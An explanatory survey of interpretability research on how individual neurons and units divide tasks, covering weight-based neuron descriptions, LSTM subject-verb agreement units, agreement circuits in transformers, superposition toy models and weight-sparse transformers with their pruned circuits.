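Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each gate channel and write 40 passages that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel counted as faithful if the matching passages activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. To score completeness, they took passages that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched each one. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from five.

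ROTATE was compared with two baselines that use features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. For each neuron, the baselines use the features closest to its weights. The table gives the better baseline's result in each case.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
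| Faithfulness, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better in every comparison, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the stream rather than to split up neurons. In a smaller test on Gemma, a simpler method that repeatedly took the top 50 tokens of the ordinary projection and masked them scored only 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness.

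ROTATE finds channels without running the model on any text. But the language model that wrote the descriptions in these tests was given passages matching each channel as well as the channel's top tokens, so the scores do not show how well someone could describe a neuron from its weights alone.

Avrahamy and colleagues also ablated channels by subtracting them from the neuron's weights. On the input side, they took the 1,000 passages that activated each neuron most and matched each passage to the channel v with the largest v·x, where x is the stream. Removing the matching channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. Part of this difference follows from the matching, because removing a channel of length 1 lowers the gate reading by (w·v)(v·x). But the algebra does not guarantee that the drop will be nearly complete or that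 other channels will have so little effect.

One test of the output side inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt in place of a token's vector and had the model describe it. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's words 87% to 90% rarer in the model's answers. Removing a different channel instead made those words 14% to 24% more common on average, with wide variation between cases. This shows that the channels carry separate content that the model can decode. The test does not measure how the neuron affects ordinary text, where later layers also act on its output.

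The channels help explain how neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B does two jobs. It activates positively on code and formal text about minus signs and opposites, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate vector has a channel for "negative" and another for "until", so either kind of text can open the gate. The linear input vector then sets the activation's sign, because it lines up with the first kind of text and points away from the second. A positive activation promotes words such as "positive" and "negative", and a negative one promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

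Weight-based descriptions seem to help most on text that activates a neuron moderately. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language-model judge preferred descriptions built from ROTATE channels over those from a leading activation-based method in 63% to 69% of comparisons on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation. Descriptions based on top examples naturally cover a neuron's strongest responses best, and on the 100 strongest passages ROTATE was nearly tied with another method that combined activating text with ordinary vocabulary projection.

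### Tracing features back to tokens

Vocabulary channels describe a neuron without using its connections to earlier neurons. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that uses those connections. WeightLens works on transcoder features instead of raw neurons, so its results depend partly on how well the transcoder imitates the original layer.

WeightLens works through the model from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it first compares the feature's input vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with unusually high scores. Next, it calculates the feature's virtual weights from features in earlier layers, keeps the unusually large ones, and adds the tokens that describe those earlier features. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards the tokens that don't activate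 the feature. The method needs no dataset, and no language model to write explanations, but the final step uses activations.

The single-token check is necessary because large weights often point to the wrong tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, feature 8684 in layer 20 activates on forms of the word "all", but the tokens closest to its input vector include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A large virtual weight from a feature in layer 18 is more informative. That feature also activates on "all", and its own closest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". In a graph of how the model processed the prompt "The team completed all", this connection was again one of the strongest. Another Gemma feature activates on mentions of insects that live on plants, but one of its strongest virtual weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages, a misleading connection that the check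 removes.

The check sometimes also removes a correct lead. Feature 9607 in layer 3 activates on Python code that draws plots, and it has a large virtual weight from an earlier feature that detects words such as "plots" and "plotted". These words do not activate feature 9607 when they appear alone, so WeightLens discards them. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but has nothing to do with plotting. The resulting description is accurate but leaves out the plotting code. To tell whether the connection from the plotting words matters, researchers have to run the model on longer passages.

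WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. When a language model used its descriptions to write text that activates the feature, they generally worked at least as well as activation-based descriptions. They did worse on a test of whether the feature activates only on what the description covers, which would be expected if many features also respond to contexts that no single token can reproduce.

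### Which layers and neurons resist

WeightLens works best in early layers, where many features respond to a particular token regardless of context. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with a valid description drops in the middle layers and partly recovers later. The share is especially low in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B because most features there depend on very specific contexts. This drop does not occur in GPT-2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the way Gemma and Llama encode token positions, but they did not test this. Features without a valid weight-based description also tended to have poor activation-based ones, so some of them may be hard to describe with either method.

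ROTATE shows a different pattern because it compares neurons with the vocabulary instead of tracing connections back to input tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, faithfulness was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 and rose to 0.71 in layer 18. An early layer's output passes through many later layers, so it need not use the same directions as the final word scores. In Gemma, however, faithfulness stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 in all five layers tested, and completeness was lowest in layer 24, close to the output.

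Some neurons have no topic that vocabulary projection could reveal. Avrahamy and colleagues mention some that track position in the text and others that regulate the model's confidence. A neuron can make a model less confident by lengthening the final stream vector in a direction that favours no word. Layer normalisation then shrinks the rest of the vector, which brings the word scores closer together. The neuron's projection would look almost flat, although its effect on the output could be large.

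The classification by cosines also leaves much unexplained. About three quarters of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B fall into the orthogonal output class, where the cosines show only that a neuron writes something different from what it reads. The first layer varies greatly between models. Gerstner and Schütze took their six detailed examples from the last few layers and chose neurons with clear vocabulary projections, so neurons elsewhere may be much harder to interpret.

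One response is to stop treating the neuron as the basic unit. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, describes methods that split a model's weights into components. The components not needed for a given input must be ablatable in any combination. The methods apply to both attention and MLP layers, and a component can span several neurons.

A neuron's weights may not determine how much input it takes to activate it, even if the directions it reads are clear. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in the language model Phi-2, this threshold depends on the residual stream's component along a reference direction. The neuron's dot product with that component acts like an extra bias. If it contributes −3, for example, the rest of the input has to contribute more than 3 to make the neuron's total positive. Biases elsewhere in the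 model supply only 41% to 47% of the component. When the input was a single repeated token, the component fell from 6.8 to 0.9 in layer 8, which changed the neurons' thresholds while their weights stayed the same.

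## How do connected units divide a task between them?

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, even though "car", the noun just before the verb, is singular. A network that predicts text one word at a time has to detect the subject's number, keep it while processing "near the car", and use it to choose between "greet" and "greets". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues worked out how one language model divides these jobs between its units. They examined the units' activity and the weights between them, and carried out ablations.

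In earlier work, Gulordava and colleagues had trained the model to predict the next word in English Wikipedia text. It has two hidden layers of 650 units each and is recurrent, meaning that each layer's outputs after one word are part of its input at the next. Its training did not specifically target subject-verb agreement.

### The LSTM cell

The model's units are long short-term memory (LSTM) cells. Each has a memory, called the cell state, and three gates that take values between 0 and 1. At word t, the unit updates its memory C and computes its output h:

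Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(Cₜ)

The forget gate, f, sets how much of the old memory stays. The candidate, g, is a possible new value between −1 and 1, and the input gate, i, sets how much of it enters the memory. The tanh function then maps the memory to a value between −1 and 1, and the output gate, o, sets how much of that value the unit passes on.

Each gate has its own incoming weights. For the input gate, the calculation is

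iₜ = σ(u·xₜ + w·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, xₜ is the input from the layer below, and hₜ₋₁ holds the outputs of all the units in the layer after the previous word. The other two gates and the candidate have the same form with different weights (and tanh instead of σ for the candidate). An LSTM unit therefore has four sets of incoming weights, and one unit can influence what another stores, when it stores it, or how long it keeps it.

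Suppose a unit stores the grammatical number of "boy" in "the boy near the cars greets". At "boy", the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is −0.9, so the memory becomes −0.9. If the forget gate is then 1 and the input gate 0 until the verb, the memory stays at −0.9, even if "cars" produces a candidate of +0.9. But if both gates were 0.5 at "cars", the memory would become −0.45 + 0.45 = 0, and the unit would lose the subject's number.

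### Two units that store number

Lakretz and colleagues tested the network on sentences built from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Zeroing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, had an unusually large effect on accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

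| Sentence type | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
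| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. Removing no other unit consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the hard sentences. On a set of natural sentences, removing 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing 988 made little difference, so a test on natural text alone would have missed the singular unit.

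The activity of the two units fits the idea that they store grammatical number. When the subject was singular, unit 988's input gate opened at the subject and then closed, while its forget gate stayed high. Its memory kept a large negative value past the second noun and up to the verb. Unit 776 did the same for plural subjects. The input gates departed from the ideal pattern only by staying slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

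Both units feed the output layer directly, and their outgoing weights to singular verbs are clearly separated from those to plural verbs. The signs of these weights match the negative values the units store, because a negative value multiplied by a negative weight raises a verb's score. For example, if unit 988 has an output of −0.8 and weights of −0.5 to "greets" and +0.5 to "greet", it raises the score of "greets" by 0.4 and lowers the score of "greet" by 0.4.

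### The unit that controls the gates

Some signal has to hold the number units' gates in position between the subject and the verb, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They fitted a linear model to predict how many phrases were still open at each word from the units' activity. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises from 1 at "ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". The model explained 85% of the variation in the count in new sentences and relied heavily on a small group of units. On most of the tasks with a noun between the subject and the verb, removing this group lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size did.

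One member of the group, unit 1150, had an unusually clear activity pattern. Its activity rose between the subject and its verb and dropped sharply after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them.

Unit 1150 also has exceptional connections to the number units. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each weight into a gate by the highest activity of the unit it came from, then expressed the results as z-scores, which are distances from the average in standard deviations. The connections from unit 1150 to the forget gates of 776 and 988 had z-scores of 8.1 and 11.2, and those to their input gates had z-scores of −16.2 and −7.2.

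Suppose unit 1150 has an output of 0.8 and weights of 5 to the number unit's forget gate and −5 to its input gate. If we ignore all other inputs, the forget gate is at σ(4) = 0.98 and the input gate is at σ(−4) = 0.02. The number unit keeps 98% of its memory at each word and takes in almost nothing new. If unit 1150's output changes to −0.8 after the verb, the gate values swap, so the number unit drops its old memory and can store a new subject's number.

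The number units also inhibit each other. The weights connecting them are positive, but both units have negative activity between the subject and the verb, so each pushes the other's input and forget gates towards zero. This makes the network less likely to store "singular" and "plural" at the same time.

The evidence for unit 1150's role comes more from its activity and connections than from ablation. Removing it alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other inputs can probably keep the gates in position to some extent. Cutting only its connections to the number units would be a more direct test, but Lakretz and colleagues do not report doing this.

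### Short-range units for easier sentences

Removing either number unit hardly reduced the network's accuracy on sentences such as "the boys greet", so other units must also carry number. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the other units' activity at the subject. They then applied it to those units' activity at later words, in sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

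The classifier worked for the next few words, but its area under the curve (AUC) fell to zero around the second noun. An AUC of 1 means perfect classification, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means the answer is always wrong. The activity therefore still encoded a number, but it was now the number of "car" instead of "boys".

They identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Like units 776 and 988, these units have outgoing weights that separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

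So the network has one mechanism that follows the most recent noun and another that keeps the subject's number, and the two conflict in hard sentences. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always favoured the right verb, even when the network predicted the wrong one. The short-range units may have outweighed them in those cases, but nobody has tested this in the network.

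### What each kind of evidence adds

Activity alone would not have identified units 776 and 988 as essential, because the subject's grammatical number can be decoded from many units when the network reads the subject. Outgoing weights would have suggested at least twelve number units, without showing that ten of them lose the subject's number at the next noun. Ablation identified the two units that the network needs for the hard sentences, but the results would look much the same if unit 776 only held open a gate in another unit that stored the number. Ablating one unit at a time also missed the short-range units, because they can compensate for one another.

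Together, the results support a more specific claim about unit 776. Its activity shows what it stores and for how long, its incoming weights suggest how the network times the storage, its outgoing weights show how the stored grammatical number influences the verb, and ablation shows that the network depends on the unit.

From this explanation, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* that a network with so few number units could not store two subjects' numbers at once. In "the boys that the farmer near the cars watches know the daughters", the number units are still storing "plural" for "boys" when "farmer" arrives, so the network should fail on "watches". It should do better without "near the cars", because the short-range units can then handle "farmer watches".

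In tests, an Italian LSTM made systematic errors on the inner verb, which put its accuracy there below chance. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but their accuracy stayed above chance.

The failure is weaker support for the mechanism because networks without LSTM cells fail in a similar way. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports that transformers made almost no errors when the inner subject and verb were adjacent. On the longer sentences, every transformer tested did worse than chance when a singular inner subject came between two plural nouns. But *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a large model given two worked examples in its prompt did better than people on almost all of the nested structures. The earlier tests had given the models no examples.

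### Do other networks divide the task in the same way?

In the Italian study, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues found that parts of this division recurred across 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. In every network, removing fewer than four units was enough to reduce performance to chance when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units.

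But seven of the 19 networks used a single unit for both singular and plural. In the Italian network trained by Gulordava and colleagues, for example, unit 815 stores a negative value for singular subjects and a positive one for plural subjects. The networks also had long-range units for grammatical gender, and removing three units brought accuracy on gender agreement close to chance. The team did not search for syntax units in Italian, so this study does not show whether a counterpart of unit 1150 also recurs there.

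A different method found more units that take part in the task in the original English network. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) objected in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* that setting a unit to zero does not necessarily switch off its function, and that testing every combination of units would take too long. Their method instead learns which few units to change, and what values to give them, to switch the verb from singular to plural or back.

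Changing three or four selected units at every word was enough to switch the verb in more than 99% of sentences. The method selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also selected first-layer units 79 and 498 in every run, although ablating units one at a time had not identified them.

When De Cao and colleagues intervened only at the subject, changing about five units was enough to switch the verb in 89% of sentences. These units were all in the first layer, so they did not include units 776 or 988. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the first-layer units start the number memory and other units then maintain it. This would add an earlier stage to the division of labour, but they did not trace the connections between the two groups.

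### Controllers and integrators

Lakretz and colleagues began with a grammatical task and searched for the units involved in it. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) asked how long each unit in the same English network retains any kind of context, and whether that duration is related to the unit's connections.

One study measured the timescales of a network's units using 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each split at a comma followed by "and". The network read each second half after its real first half, and again after 30 unrelated first halves. Because the words of the second half were always the same, any difference in a unit's activity had to come from the first half. A unit's timescale was the number of words it took for this difference to fall by half.

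About 70% of the second-layer units had timescales below three words, and only about 13% were above seven. Unit 1150 had a timescale of about seven words, while the two number units had timescales of only about three. The number units' timescales may be short because a new clause soon brings a new subject, whose number replaces the old one. Timescales were similar on Wikipedia text (r = 0.82). After a full stop, most units kept almost no earlier context.

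Chien and colleagues looked at the weights from each unit to the input and forget gates of the others. Units with longer timescales tended to have more strong outgoing connections, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). Unit 1150 had more of them than any other unit.

To find a possible control group, Chien and colleagues kept only the 258 largest weights, then repeatedly removed units with fewer than five of these connections until every remaining unit had at least five to others in the group. This procedure, called k-core analysis, uses only the wiring, but the group it found contained many units with medium or long timescales. They called its members controllers. They called another group of long-timescale units, whose outgoing connections resembled the average pattern in the layer, integrators.

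They removed nine controllers or ten integrators and measured the change in the probability of the correct next word. The table compares each result with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen second-layer units. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Units removed | All words | Last word of each sentence |
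|---|---|---|
| Controllers | much more harm (−4.85) | less harm (0.67) |
| Integrators | less harm (2.50) | slightly more harm (−0.34) |

The two groups clearly differ, but the idea that integrators gather context for the end of a sentence depends on the smallest effect in the table. Removing the controllers also did surprisingly little harm to predictions of the last word, where control over long-term memory should matter most. Analyzing the wiring identified units that matter for prediction but didn't show what information they carry, and the function of almost all the long-timescale units is still unknown.

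The link between timescale and wiring did not hold in every recurrent network. It appeared in an LSTM that predicts text one character at a time (r = 0.24), although that network had no recognisable integrators. The correlation was −0.05 in a word-level LSTM with 100 units per layer and −0.10 in a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have two gates instead of an LSTM's three. Both of these networks still had only a few units with long timescales, so the scarcity of such units generalised better than the wiring pattern.

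These comparisons were preliminary, and the networks differed in quality. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 52 for the original LSTM, 99 for the smaller one and 118 for the GRU network. Chien and colleagues also caution that it is hard to choose equivalent cut-offs for "strong" connections in an LSTM and a GRU. A better-trained GRU network could still show such a link, but these results give no reason to assume that long-timescale units are generally well connected.

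### Agreement in transformers

An attention head in a transformer can copy the subject's number straight to the position where the model predicts the verb, so the model doesn't have to carry it through every intervening word. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reports signs of two mechanisms in GPT-2. The researchers used activation patching to measure each neuron's effect on the choice of verb form, replacing the neuron's activation with its value when the subject's number was reversed.

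When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects of the most important neurons grew towards the last layers. When other words came between subject and verb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Even a single adverb produced the second pattern, whereas the LSTM's short-range units could handle an adverb. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet, whose training presents words in many different orders, showed only one.

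The role of single components is harder to establish in GPT-2 models. In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest effects were weaker and spread over more layers. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that no single circuit was essential for subject-verb agreement in a GPT-2 model, perhaps because several circuits redundantly compute whether the subject is singular or plural.

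Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) come closer to the detail of the LSTM work in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. In Gemma 2B, they found an attention head that writes the subject's number along one direction of the residual stream. Neuron 2069 in the same layer reads this signal. The head's output has a positive dot product with the neuron's input weights for plural subjects and a negative one for singular subjects. The neuron's output weights promote "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "has" when it is negative. Like unit 815 in the Italian LSTM, the neuron handles both singular and plural.

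Adding the direction found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences switched the predicted verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This test shows that the model uses the head's signal, but not how much the model depends on neuron 2069 in particular.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, preserved almost all of its preference for the correct verb when they fixed every other neuron at its average activation. They counted a neuron separately at each word position.

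*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account so far, describing a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in pythia-1b, a 16-layer model. Ten neurons act at the subject and detect plurals. One, for example, averages an activation of 3.55 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and non-nouns. The head then carries the subject's grammatical number to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons act.

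Three of these eight neurons promote the correct verb form. The other five work against it, and fixing them at their average activations increased the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%.

To measure the circuit's importance, Yao and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the wrong verb from that of the correct one. The difference was 3.48 in the intact model and 0.76 when they fixed the whole circuit at its average activations, a 78% drop. When they gave the circuit its activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the difference became −2.29. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, so the circuit accounted for 83% of the change. It worked about as well on sentences with relative clauses and on Wikipedia sentences. But when an adverb came just before the verb, the circuit's share of the reversal dropped to 42%, so other neurons probably contribute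 in those sentences.

The model had learned agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and its accuracy changed little after that, but the division of labour within the circuit continued to change. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons at the subject to account for half of the effect, compared with about 31 by the end of training.

Yao and colleagues used a method similar to path patching to see which head each neuron worked through. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through a head in layer 15, but by the end most worked through one in layer 13. Many of the same neurons stayed important throughout, so a neuron can keep contributing to a task while its path to the output changes.

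## Do fewer connections make a unit more specialised?

Each neuron in Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. Training leaves almost none of those weights at exactly zero, so researchers have to work out afterwards which ones matter. They can instead train a network whose units have only a few connections each. If dense wiring makes units polysemantic, those units should have narrower roles.

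### Three features in two dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic units is that a network has more features to represent than it has units. Here a feature is a property of the input that helps with the task, such as a curve at a certain angle or the name of a particular person. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' activations. In superposition, these directions overlap, which lets the network represent more features than it has units. Researchers had suspected for years that networks do this before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks whose features they had chosen.

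Their simplest network squeezes a list of features, x, into a smaller number of units, h, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, so the second line reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction.

Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and only two units. The features' directions have to overlap, but they can spread out evenly by pointing to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. If every active feature has a value of 1 and b is zero, the network recovers the following:

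| Features on | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The −0.5 that one feature adds to another's reading is interference, like that between neurons that share directions of the residual stream. The ReLU removes it when only one feature is on, but when all three are on, the features cancel and the units have the same values as when none is on. Without the ReLU, interference would cause errors even with one feature on. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains from superposition.

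The triangle is worthwhile when features rarely coincide. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the triangle's average error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and always guess p for C, which has an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.5, its error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the alternative. At p = 0.01, its error is 0.00015, about 65 times smaller than the alternative's 0.0099.

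Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks represented more features when the features were rarer. With five features of unequal importance that were always on, a network with two hidden dimensions represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When five equally important features were each on 5% of the time, a network of the same size represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. They also point out that many features of language are far rarer than that, since language models know about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens.

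*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as dividing a limited capacity. Each feature gets between zero and one dimension, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the triangle, each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension.

Superposition makes the units polysemantic because the features' directions no longer match the units. In the triangle, the first unit computes A − 0.5B − 0.5C and the second computes 0.87B − 0.87C, so neither represents a single feature. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on each hidden unit, and these often contained both polysemantic units and monosemantic ones, which respond to only one feature. Units for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many others had a large weight from one feature and smaller weights from several more. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come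 from its main feature, so the unit would seem specialised to anyone who looked only at those activations.

Five of the triangle's six possible weights are non-zero. Even if the network were limited to three non-zero weights, A and B could still share a unit by having opposite weights. But with three non-zero weights and three units, each feature can have its own unit. A limit on connections therefore separates features best when combined with more units.

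Having enough units for every feature does not guarantee that each unit specialises, so a polysemantic unit (one that responds to several features) is not proof that a network had too few units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many units as features. Random starting weights can attach several features to the same unit, and a training penalty that keeps activity sparse can keep them there.

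### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues combined few connections with many units. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. By holding the number of non-zero weights fixed, they could widen a model without adding connections.

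Each neuron in these models reads from and writes to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so most virtual weights are exactly zero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to rule out interference.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the correct continuation is ".add" if a variable was defined earlier as a set, and "+=" if it was defined as a string.

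They then pruned the model separately for each task. A node in their circuits is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a read from or write to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. They removed nodes by mean ablation, which fixes a node's activation at its average over the training text. They searched for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the average task loss at 0.15, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

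The circuits in a sparse model were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary.

But circuit size here means the number of edges, so sparse circuits are smaller partly because they have fewer non-zero weights. In a dense circuit, ten neurons that read from ten dimensions have 100 edges, because every weight is non-zero. A sparse circuit with the same nodes might have 15. The smaller count makes the circuit easier to draw and check, but it doesn't show that each neuron does fewer things.

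### The string-closing circuit

The clearest example is the circuit that closes strings. Each string opens with a bracket and either a double or single quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind of mark.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening token and write to two dimensions of the residual stream. One dimension becomes positive after either a single or a double quotation mark, so it records where the string began. The other becomes positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, so it records the type of mark.

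An attention head in a later layer then carries the type to the end of the string. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far, and gives a larger share of its attention to positions whose keys match better. It then adds up the values at those positions, weighted by their shares. In this circuit, the first signal is the key and the second is the value, while the query is roughly constant.

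Suppose there are ten positions, and the query and key give a score of 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 everywhere else. The attention shares are proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening mark gets 148 / (148 + 9), or 94%. If the value there is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. A positive output promotes the double mark, and a negative output promotes the single one.

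The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components are the two neurons, the channel that compares queries with keys, and the channel that carries the value. Together they have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but this task uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training text and found that only some had exactly one meaning. "Quote detector" therefore describes what a node does in this task and may leave out part of its role.

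Even so, a person could examine all 41 connections, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that researchers could understand this circuit without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, whose six main channels have 283 connections.

The counting circuit is good evidence that a pruned circuit can describe the full model. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This method should fail on long lists because extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.025 over 80. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a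 similar method.

### What sparse training costs

For a given level of ability, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying circuits, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Sparse training also leaves many neurons that never activate.

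In a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but also worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

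### Circuits that pruning creates

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the way the circuit does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories and tested whether this was true on three tasks.

Drori measured circuits by their number of nodes instead of edges. On two tasks, choosing a pronoun to match a name and a harder version with two names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of sparse models is therefore not just a result of counting edges, but it varies between tasks.

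Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the "right" answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model trained on ordinary stories would have a circuit for this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the original task. Removing many nodes at once can evidently leave a combination that does something the full model never did. One commenter on Drori's post suggested this happens because a search can remove sets of important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way.

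Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative for female names and close to zero otherwise, whereas in the original model it was positive for male names. Another node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

The task with two names shows how this can mislead. The pronoun has to match the first name, but the two names had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it did not rely on this shortcut. But many pruning runs found only a circuit that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

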